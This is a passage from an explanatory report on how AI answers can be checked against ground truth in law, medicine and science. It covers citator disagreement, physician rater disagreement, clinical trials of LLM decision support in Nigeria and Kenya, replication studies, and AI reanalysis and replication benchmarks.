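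The citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite often disagree about whether a later case treats an earlier one negatively. In a 2018 study, the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator had marked the treatment as negative. According to LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), all three did so in only 53 pairs, or 15%, and they agreed on the type of negative treatment in about 11%. Hellyer also read the opinions and found that Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments and BCite more than two-thirds.

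Hellyer's 85% disagreement rate covers only pairs that at least one service had marked, so it does not apply to citations in general. In most of the pairs he left out, the services were probably right to agree that nothing was wrong, though any negative treatment that all three missed would also be among them. Some of the errors he found were serious. Each service mislabelled at least one of the four cases in the sample that the US Supreme Court had overruled, and one service mislabelled three.

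Even a perfect citator would miss some outdated law, because it assesses cases, not the statements an AI system takes from them. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and which had a positive mark from the citator Shepard's. But the answer relied on a passage in *Reynolds* describing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022.

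Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because its designers had suppressed citations with red flags. Without the citation, readers didn't see the flag that would have warned them about the case.

### A court ruling as ground truth

A court ruling can make a legal claim true. If a court orders a tenant to pay $900 in rent, the tenant owes $900, because the order is what Searle calls a declaration, a statement that brings about the fact it states. A ruling can't change physical facts. If a court convicts a driver of doing 29 miles per hour in a 20 zone, the driver is liable to a penalty, but may have been doing only 20 if the speed gun was faulty.

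Rulings on the law can also change on appeal. Washington State required lawyers and others who held small sums for clients to pool the money in accounts whose interest went to charity. In 2001 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this automatically counted as taking the clients' property. Later that year a larger group of its judges overruled them, holding that the answer depended on the circumstances. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the state's win by five votes to four because the clients had lost nothing that required compensation, but it considered the three judges' approach more consistent with its own precedents.

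An answer key that recorded only who won would have the same entry for the last two rulings, even though the courts gave different reasons. In the 2024 audit, Westlaw's tool wrongly reported the first panel's holding as the Ninth Circuit's position.

Hart compared a final court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's decision is final, but players can still say it is wrong because the scorer is supposed to apply a scoring rule. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer decides, no decision could be wrong. In the same way, a final ruling settles a dispute without proving that the court read the law correctly.

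A ruling is also weak evidence of how well someone reasoned beforehand. The clients in *Brown* lost by one vote, but that does not show that a lawyer who gave them a 45% chance of winning was wrong. A lawyer who predicted the state's win for a bad reason was right only by luck. Distinguishing good forecasters from lucky ones requires comparing their predictions with rulings in many cases.

Sometimes a later ruling should not count against an earlier answer. In *Dobbs* the Supreme Court said that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision behind *Casey*, had been "egregiously wrong from the start", but lower courts had to apply *Casey* until *Dobbs* was decided. If an AI system had answered in 2021 that *Casey* governed abortion restrictions, it would have described the law in force accurately, and a grader should not use *Dobbs* to mark it wrong.

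## Expert opinion, laboratory tests and patient outcomes in medicine

A patient either has malaria or doesn't, regardless of the diagnosis, whereas a court can make a tenant owe $900 by ordering it. Every method of finding out whether a patient has the disease is sometimes wrong.

### Four standards

Suppose a woman comes to a clinic in northern Nigeria with a fever, and an AI system advises the health worker to give her malaria tablets. A checker could judge the advice by any of four standards:

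- *Guideline*: Compare the advice with written rules for care. If the clinic's rules allow malaria drugs only after a positive test, the advice breaks them.
- *Expert rating*: Ask a physician whether the advice is appropriate, either from the notes or after examining her.
- *Diagnostic test*: Test her blood for malaria.
- *Patient outcome*: Find out whether she recovers.

The same advice can meet one standard and fail another. The advice breaks the guideline even if she has malaria and the tablets cure her. She may also recover without having had malaria, if a passing virus caused the fever.

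Guidelines are easy to apply but cover only the situations their writers anticipated. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, added automatic reminders about some common conditions to its records system in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other efforts to improve quality. Penda still found significant weaknesses in how its clinicians took histories, made diagnoses and managed patients.

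Diagnostic tests also have error rates, which matter most when a disease is rare. A hypothetical malaria test detects 95% of infections and clears 95% of uninfected people. If 26 of 1,000 patients have malaria, the test will find about 25 of them but also flag about 49 of the other 974, so about two-thirds of the positive results will be false.

Outcomes depend on much more than the advice. The health worker may ignore it, the patient may not take the tablets, and many illnesses get better without treatment. Some outcomes can look better after bad care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect a prescription may be more satisfied when they get one, even if they don't need it.

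### How often physicians disagree

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians decide whether an AI system's answer to a health question meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of question, answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

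Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in the judgements came from strict or lenient physicians and how much from hard or easy criteria. Physicians accounted for 2.4% and criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Removing the strictest physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

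The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers that they recognised and agreed about. Overall, physicians judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time. Two people who said yes at random that often would disagree on 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed much more often than they would by chance.

Missing context was linked to more disagreement, but medical uncertainty was not. Physicians had separately classified the kind of uncertainty in 8,526 of the cases. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or left out information, 13.4% of those in which the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty. One plausible reason is that physicians imagine different patients when a user asks about a headache without giving an age or other symptoms. When medicine has no settled answer, they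 may still agree that a good response should say so.

This classification explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't seem to have adjusted for the criteria, so part of the gap could be due to vague questions having criteria that were harder to judge.

About 94% of the cases had only two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed. No physician graded the same case twice, so there is no way to tell from the data how often physicians would have disagreed with themselves. In one study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reviewed borderline breast biopsies a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

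Using more raters does not always produce a single answer. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians rated how urgently the patient needed care in each of 667 cases. In 217 cases, about a third, their ratings were too far apart to give one label. The researchers kept all the ratings for these cases and tested whether AI models' answers were similarly spread.

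Physicians also write standards that other physicians don't meet. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, asked physicians in China to answer 285 medical cases. Other physicians marked the answers against a rubric, a list of 30 written criteria for each case. On average, the answers met about 10. The researchers had removed cases that were easy for AI models, but a low score on such a rubric still doesn't mean that an answer is worse than physicians usually give.

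### A Nigerian study with several standards

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, judged the same care plans by several standards. Between January and May 2025, they enrolled 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each visit had five steps:

1. *First plan*: A health worker with a three-year diploma saw the patient and wrote a plan with diagnoses, tests and treatments.
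2. *AI feedback*: A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. *Examination*: A physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient independently. Nobody carried out the health worker's plans.
4. *Extra tests*: Researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them.
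5. *Rating*: The physician read the test results and then rated the two plans, labelled A and B, without being told which one had followed the AI feedback.

Three academic physicians in Kano also reviewed the notes of 59 patients, again without knowing which plan was which.

The blinding was imperfect. Because of a software error, plan A was always the unassisted one until 25 February. The researchers therefore used the physicians' ratings only for the 491 later patients, 450 of whom appear in the main results. Even among these patients, physicians who guessed which plan was AI-assisted were right 58% of the time. They tended to rate a plan higher if they believed it was AI-assisted, but adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the estimated effects.

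### Physicians at the clinic and reviewers of the notes

The AI feedback led health workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. The workers reported that the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement with AI assistance. They found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and assistance lowered this by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. About 43% of unassisted plans missed a diagnosis, and assistance did not change that. The share of plans with missing medicines fell 2.5 points from 38%, while tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

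The academic reviewers were much more positive. The table shows how AI assistance changed the ratings of the same 59 patients' plans, in percentage points.

| Rating | Academic reviewers | Physicians at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plan could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plan raises the risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plan is less harmful than the alternative | +25.4 | −7.1 |

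All four of the reviewers' changes were statistically significant, and none of the physicians' were. But 59 patients are too few for precise estimates. For the share of plans with an error, the physicians' ratings are compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of 6, so the two groups may have disagreed less than they appear to in the table. The results also don't apply to all 660 patients, because the researchers picked these 59 based on the clinic physician having rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or seen a large difference between the plans.

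Much of the gap seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to do more for them, and the academic reviewers expected greater benefits from this than the physicians did. Under the clinic-specific guidelines in the model's instructions, high blood pressure was a low priority unless the patient showed signs of a severe heart condition. In the example Abaluck and colleagues print, the model's output nevertheless flagged a reading of 163/107 to the health worker as needing urgent attention.

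The same advice was therefore a mistake under the guideline but an improvement by the academic reviewers' standard. The reviewers had more training, but the physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that these patients would keep up long-term treatment. Only patient outcomes over several years could show who was right, and the study could not measure them because nobody received the care in the health workers' plans.

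### What the laboratory tests showed

The test results show which patients each plan would have tested, and whether those patients turned out to have the condition.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients with a positive result** | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Tested under the health worker's first plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested under the AI-assisted plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
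| Tested under the physician's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| **Patients with a negative result** | 560 | 339 | 400 |
| Tested under the health worker's first plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tested under the AI-assisted plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

AI assistance removed 22 unnecessary malaria tests but added 13 unnecessary tests for urinary infections and 23 for anaemia. It also led health workers to find one more infection and one more case of anaemia. The additional anaemia tests were poorly targeted, since only one of the 24 additional patients (4%) had the condition, compared with 11% of everyone in the table.

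The assisted plans missed one case of malaria that the first plans would have caught. The AI had advised the health worker to confirm that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker misunderstood, deleted the test and kept the drug.

The study had too few positive results to detect a modest improvement in finding these conditions. It took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. Many of the negative results, including 227 of the 339 for urinary infections, did not come from a laboratory, because the researchers counted patients without relevant symptoms as negative. The results were similar when the researchers analyzed only the patients who had taken a test.

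### What a written record leaves out

A reviewer who has only the notes can check whether a plan is consistent with them, but not whether they are an accurate and complete account of the patient's condition. Suppose a health worker fails to ask a tired patient about bleeding and writes "tired, sleeping badly, advised rest". The note makes sense, but it would read the same whether or not the patient was anaemic. If the patient were bleeding, a physician who asked about it would find out.

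The AI in the Nigerian study had the same limitation because it received only the note. It could help a health worker write a fuller, more coherent plan, which a reader would probably rate higher, without identifying what the health worker had missed.

Missing information explains only part of the results, though. The academic reviewers could read the physician's notes and all the test results as well as the health worker's account. Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5, which had no contact with the patients, assess harm for the larger group. Its assessments showed no significant benefit from AI assistance either.

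The researchers also tested how much the AI's advice improved with better information. They combined the health worker's plan with the physician's description of the patient and generated the feedback again. The suggestions about laboratory tests moved somewhat closer to the physician's choices. But the AI still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

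Agreement with the physician is also an imperfect standard. The physicians judged each plan against their own diagnosis, so a health worker who was right when the physician was wrong could lose marks. The physicians saw the extra test results before rating the plans, which would have corrected some of their mistakes, but those tests covered only three conditions.

### Two studies at Penda Health

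Two studies at Penda Health in Kenya followed patients whose clinicians used AI advice while treating them. Both tested AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, a model since surpassed by newer ones. The tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem.

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

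The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. For diagnoses, their kappa was 0.23, not far above the 0 expected from chance. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, but a shared preference for detailed notes could create a false one. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, which raters could judge only from what the clinician had written down.

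AI raters found 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors, a larger benefit than physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy an AI, since AI Consult was assessing their notes all day.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with AI support said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. This small difference could be due to chance, and fewer than two in five patients answered the follow-up call.

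A randomised trial followed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Its outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included:

- coming back with unresolved symptoms;
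- needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care;
- a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group the patients were in. Two members of a panel of six family physicians then independently judged whether each reported event counted as a failure, and a third decided if they disagreed. The summaries they read didn't show whether the clinician had used AI, but even this patient outcome depended partly on expert opinion.

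The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI support (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI than without it, but the trial's adjusted result favours AI. An odds ratio here is the odds of failure with AI divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours AI. The raw odds ratio is 1.08. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

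They do not explain the reversal, but very uneven patient numbers at some clinics may be the reason. The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI support and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients were sicker, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

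An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with AI | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |
| Failures without AI | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI group has a quarter fewer failures at each clinic but more failures overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Differences between clinicians can have the same effect if a few busy ones see many of the patients whose treatment fails.

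The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it mainly compares patients within the same clinic. But it is compatible with odds of failure from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure. The paper doesn't give the number of failures in each group at each clinic, so readers can't yet check whether differences between clinics explain the reversal.

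### Why rare outcomes need large trials

The precision of a trial's comparison between two groups depends mostly on how many events it records, not on how many patients it enrols. In a group of about 4,650 patients with a 2% risk of failure, chance alone would often move the number of failures up or down by 10. If AI Consult prevented a quarter of the failures in such a group, it would prevent only about 23. The trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting a benefit of that size.

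Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They attribute its limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than they expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed. The problem was that they had planned for a very large effect, since few changes to primary care could halve treatment failure.

Deaths and hospital admissions involve less judgement than treatment failure, but they are even rarer. There were 14 among patients with AI support and 17 among those without it. Simulations by two outside academics suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

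### Misleading ratings or blunt outcomes

AI feedback makes notes longer and more complete, and raters may mistake this for better care, which could explain these results. Some of the Kenyan trial's other results fit this explanation. The panel rated treatment plans as better with AI Consult, but the specific decisions that researchers could count did not improve. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, 42% of those with AI support got the right treatment, which sometimes meant no antibiotics, compared with 46% of the others, though this comparison involved only 315 patients. Clinicians with the tool also diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure no more often than those without it.

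The other explanation is that patient outcomes are too insensitive a measure to show a modest benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that pass with little treatment. Better decisions make little difference to how these patients fare. Clinicians also didn't always take the advice. The panel judged 92% of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians had fully followed only about 20%.

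The trial was too small to distinguish between these explanations. If the 2025 ratings were right, AI Consult prevents 13% of treatment errors. If treatment failures fell by the same proportion, which is a generous assumption because many failures have other causes, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting that drop would take roughly 140,000 patients under the trial's own assumptions about clustering and dropout. A trial of 9,347 would probably find no significant difference even if the ratings were accurate.

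The Nigerian study is stronger evidence against relying on ratings of notes, because the reviewers and the physicians judged the same plans and only the reviewers saw a clear improvement. But the comparison was small, and the physicians could also have been wrong. Given these studies, AI feedback probably improved the notes but is unlikely to have greatly improved patients' health. It remains unclear whether it improved care a little.

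A more sensitive trial could have a second physician examine a random sample of patients without knowing whether the first clinician had used AI. Diagnostic errors are far more common than treatment failures. The 2025 results imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI Consult, so a few thousand patients would be enough to detect a 16% reduction. The second physician could also notice what the first clinician had missed.

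## Replication and experiment as tests of scientific claims

Researchers can check a published finding in three ways. Suppose the councillor's 2016 study compared injury records from roads where the speed limit was lowered with records from similar roads where it was not.

- *Reproduction* means running the same analysis on the same records to see whether it gives the published figure.
- *Robustness testing* means analysing the same records in another reasonable way, for example with different comparison roads.
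- *Replication* means testing the same claim with new data, such as records from other towns.

Reproduction and robustness testing can expose mistakes and fragile results. Only replication looks at the world again.

SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tried all three on a large scale. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 865 researchers took part. They sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Nature* published the three main studies in April 2026.

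### Why publication is weak evidence of truth

Journals prefer positive results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 89.6% of the results in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant, which by convention means that a result at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect.

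Journals' preference for statistically significant results exaggerates effects even if every researcher is honest. Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many teams each study 206 people, the median sample in the original studies that SCORE replicated. With that many people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. Only about 30% of the teams would find a significant correlation, and all of them would overstate the effect by more than a third. If journals published only those teams' results, readers would find several studies that agreed with one another but all exaggerated the effect.

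Failed replications can be hard to publish too. The New York Times (2026) reports that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell could not replicate the results of an AI study, and that a journal rejected the replication paper because it lacked novelty. Tyner and colleagues note that a published finding is not necessarily true.

### Checking the same data again

Reproduction should be the easy part, but most authors don't share the data it requires. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and found that authors had shared them for only 144 (24%). The team tested 143 papers, rebuilding the data for some of them from public sources. The published abstract reports that 53.6% were precisely reproducible and 73.5% were at least approximately reproducible. Results counted as approximately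 reproducible if they were within 15% of the original figures, or within 0.05 for p-values.

According to the Center for Open Science, 91% of papers whose authors had shared both data and code were at least approximately reproducible, compared with 38% of those for which the team had to rebuild the dataset. A failure in the second group may only mean that the team rebuilt the dataset differently.

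Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the original data from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts. They compared effects using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations. The reanalysis came within 0.05 of the original effect in 34% of cases and within 0.20 in 57%. Conclusions matched more often, with 74% of reanalyses agreeing with the original, 24% finding no effect or proving inconclusive, and 2% finding the opposite effect. A paper's margin of error usually covers sampling variation but not the analyst's choices, so it understates how uncertain the result is.

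The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, which suggests that these easier checks can't replace replication.

### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims of positive results from 164 papers. The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

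By the most common definition, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By this definition, 151 claims (55.1%) replicated. The rate was 49.3% when each paper was weighted equally. For 9.7% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

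Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other definitions of replication, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table illustrates why by applying five of the definitions to one example, using standard formulas and simple pooling. In the example, the original study has the median figures (a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people), and the replication finds a correlation of 0.10 among 545.

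| A replication succeeds if… | Median study | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The original and new data together show a significant effect | Yes (pooled correlation 0.14) | 74.8% |
| The new effect is in the range that the original predicts for a new study | Yes, just (0.09 to 0.39) | 51.2% |
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | Yes (p = 0.02) | 49.3% |
| The new effect is inside the original's 95% confidence interval | No (0.12 to 0.37) | 38.6% |
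| The original effect is inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | No (0.02 to 0.18) | 28.6% |

All of these definitions are defensible. The third is reasonable for finding out whether an effect exists at all, but the last two matter when the size of the effect is important. The first is the easiest to meet because it counts the original study as evidence, so any exaggeration in that study carries over.

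New data can therefore settle a claim only if there is a rule for interpreting them. The rule has to be chosen before the results are known, because anyone who chooses it afterward can often pick one that gives the verdict they want.

Researchers also have to decide whether a new study tests the same claim. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed participants President Obama. A team that repeats it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which of Obama's characteristics mattered, which is part of what the original study was trying to find out.

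### What a failed replication proves

A failed replication does not prove the original claim false. The 99.6% chance of detection assumes that the original effect size was right, and publication tends to inflate effect sizes. If the true correlation is 0.10, about 35% of replications with 545 people will find no significant effect even though the effect is real.

The new team may also have made a mistake, or studied people or places that differed from the original ones in a way nobody thought important. In 1976 archaeologists discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile, which they dated to about 14,500 years ago, well before any other known evidence of people in the Americas. The New York Times reports that an independent team concluded in March 2026 that people lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute this. The newer study is not more reliable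 just because it is newer.

A successful replication can also mislead, because two studies can share a flaw. If towns tend to lower speed limits just after an unusually bad year, injuries will probably fall anyway, and a second study with the same design will find the same fall.

### Predicting which claims will replicate

Replication is slow, so SCORE also tested whether people or machines could predict the results. Mody and colleagues compared two methods in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*. In one, participants discussed each claim in structured groups, and in the other, they traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated.

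The groups classified 68% of claims correctly and the markets 73%, judged against 37 replications. With either method, a claim that replicated had a 76% chance of receiving a higher score than one that did not. The Center for Open Science's overview gives accuracies of 76% and 78%, but it uses the best-performing measure for each method.

The three AI systems built for this task in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) did worse, and none could distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

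Newer systems have improved on this. The Center for Open Science opened a public competition in 2025 and scored entries by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. According to its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, none of the 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third. In the second round, about 78% of the claims teams rated in their top fifth replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. In the third round, the figures were 61% and 29%.

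The third round had only 41 claims, and they came from health research instead of SCORE. Fewer of them replicated than in earlier rounds, and many forecasts were too optimistic. A predictor that has learned the success rate of one collection may apply it to the next.

Predictions like these can help decide which claims to replicate first, but they can't replace replication, because they rely on what people have already written about a claim. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication results, and concluded that researchers learn much more from running a replication than from the market prices.

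### Reanalysis by language models

Language models can already carry out much of a reanalysis. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 180 studies from SCORE. For each study, the model was given a claim, a dataset and the published paper, but not the original code, and it wrote and ran its own analysis five separate times.

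For 11 studies, no run produced a usable effect size. In the other 169, the model reached the paper's conclusion 80% of the time. Its average effect was within 0.05 of the original in 24% of studies and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, an open model, did about as well.

The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because every claim in the set was supported by its paper. A program that answered "supported" every time, without opening the data, would have scored 100%. The 24% probably understates how well the model reproduces results, because the original data for some studies were unavailable. For those studies the model received data from a replication, and the effect in those data may have been smaller.

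Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of the usable studies, mostly with the original data.

| Agreement with the original paper | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

This doesn't show that the model is the better analyst. The human reanalysts could choose any analysis they could defend, and some of their disagreement with a paper may have been justified. The model had instructions to test the paper's claim, which may have kept it closer to the paper's approach. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts'.

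Holtdirk and colleagues tested whether the model was following the paper's description of its methods. The share of effects within 0.05 stayed at 24% when they removed the methods section and was 22% when they provided only the abstract. They suggest that the wording of the claim and the structure of the dataset mostly determined the analysis. The model might also have read some of the papers in training. A test for memorised results showed no sign that this mattered, but could not rule out subtler effects.

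Code that runs can still give absurd results. In nine runs, the model reported a rank-sum statistic of 15 as if it were a z-score, which implied an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. The researchers caught these errors because they reviewed any effect above 10 standard deviations. That review would not have flagged a similar mistake that produced an effect of 0.4, which would have looked like a finding.

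### Where AI agents fail at replication

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole replication, using 39 studies that people had already replicated for SCORE. An agent first extracted the details of the claim and searched the web for suitable new data. It then planned and ran an analysis and decided whether the claim had replicated. The agent received the correct data for the analysis regardless of what it had found, so that a failed search would not affect the later steps.

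The agents were good at running code but poor at finding data. GPT-5 scored 95% on running the analysis. But of the 19 studies for which new data were available online, it found at least one of the human team's sources for 12 and all of them for only 3. Only the human team's choices counted as correct, so some of its other suggestions might have been usable.

GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the 39 studies. The older o3 model agreed on only 26, although it ran the code equally well. Since 20 of the claims had replicated, answering "replicated" every time would have matched 20. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating the human team's code into Python helped agents get it to run, but sometimes changed the numbers and therefore the verdict. A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran would not have detected these changes.

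All four models in the test are now well behind the best, so current agents may do much better. But about half of the 39 studies were experiments, and replicating those means recruiting new participants, so finding data online would not be enough.

### Testing AI hypotheses in the laboratory

When an AI system proposes an untested hypothesis, a laboratory can check it directly. The success rate depends partly on who chose which hypotheses to test. If a system lists 30 drugs and an expert picks the three most promising for testing, a success reflects the expert's judgement as well as the quality of the system's list.

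In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), Guan, Peltz and colleagues asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini models that propose and rank hypotheses, for ways to treat scarring of the liver. They then tested drugs in laboratory-grown liver tissue. Drugs for two of the three kinds of target that the system suggested reduced scarring, but drugs for the two targets that the researchers had picked themselves did not.

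With so few tests, this is weak evidence that the system chose better. If both lists were equally good, both successes would fall among the system's three suggestions 30% of the time. The researchers had also chosen the disease, the general type of target and the test. Another scientist told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already known to counteract scarring. If so, the experiment confirmed the suggestions but didn't show that they were new.

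In a second case, José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Their laboratory had already found the answer by experiment but had not yet published it. The system's top-ranked hypothesis, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses, matched their result. This kind of test needs no new experiment, and the system can't look up the answer. But *New Scientist* reported that the system had received an earlier paper by the same team about this DNA taking viral tails, so it had less left to work out than it first appeared.

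Simulations allow many more tests. ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) places an AI system in virtual worlds with hidden rules and gives it three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to produce a theory. The designers know the rules, so they can check the theory against them. ARIA stresses that these worlds are not real laboratories, where instruments drift and nobody has the rules to compare against.

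### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers they no longer stand behind, often because of serious errors or misconduct. If an AI system quotes a retracted paper accurately and reports its findings correctly, the citation will pass every check that the paper exists and supports the claim.

Thelwall and colleagues, in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), collected 217 widely discussed papers that were retracted or had other serious problems. They asked GPT-4o mini 30 times to assess the quality of each paper. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. They then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two-thirds of the answers were positive.

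GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and these results are weak evidence about current systems that can search the web. But searching helps only if the system checks whether a paper has been retracted. A model that answers without searching can't identify retractions issued after its training, and an old copy of a paper may not include the retraction notice. A safer method is to have a program look up every cited DOI in Crossref, the main registry for journal articles, which also publishes the Retraction Watch database.

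If a paper has been retracted, it should no longer count as support for the claim. The retraction doesn't show that the claim is false, since other studies may support it and some retractions concern ethics or authorship.

### Two tests of research judgement

Scientists also have to judge which studies are worth doing. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this judgement in AI systems, one against expert opinion and the other against experimental results.

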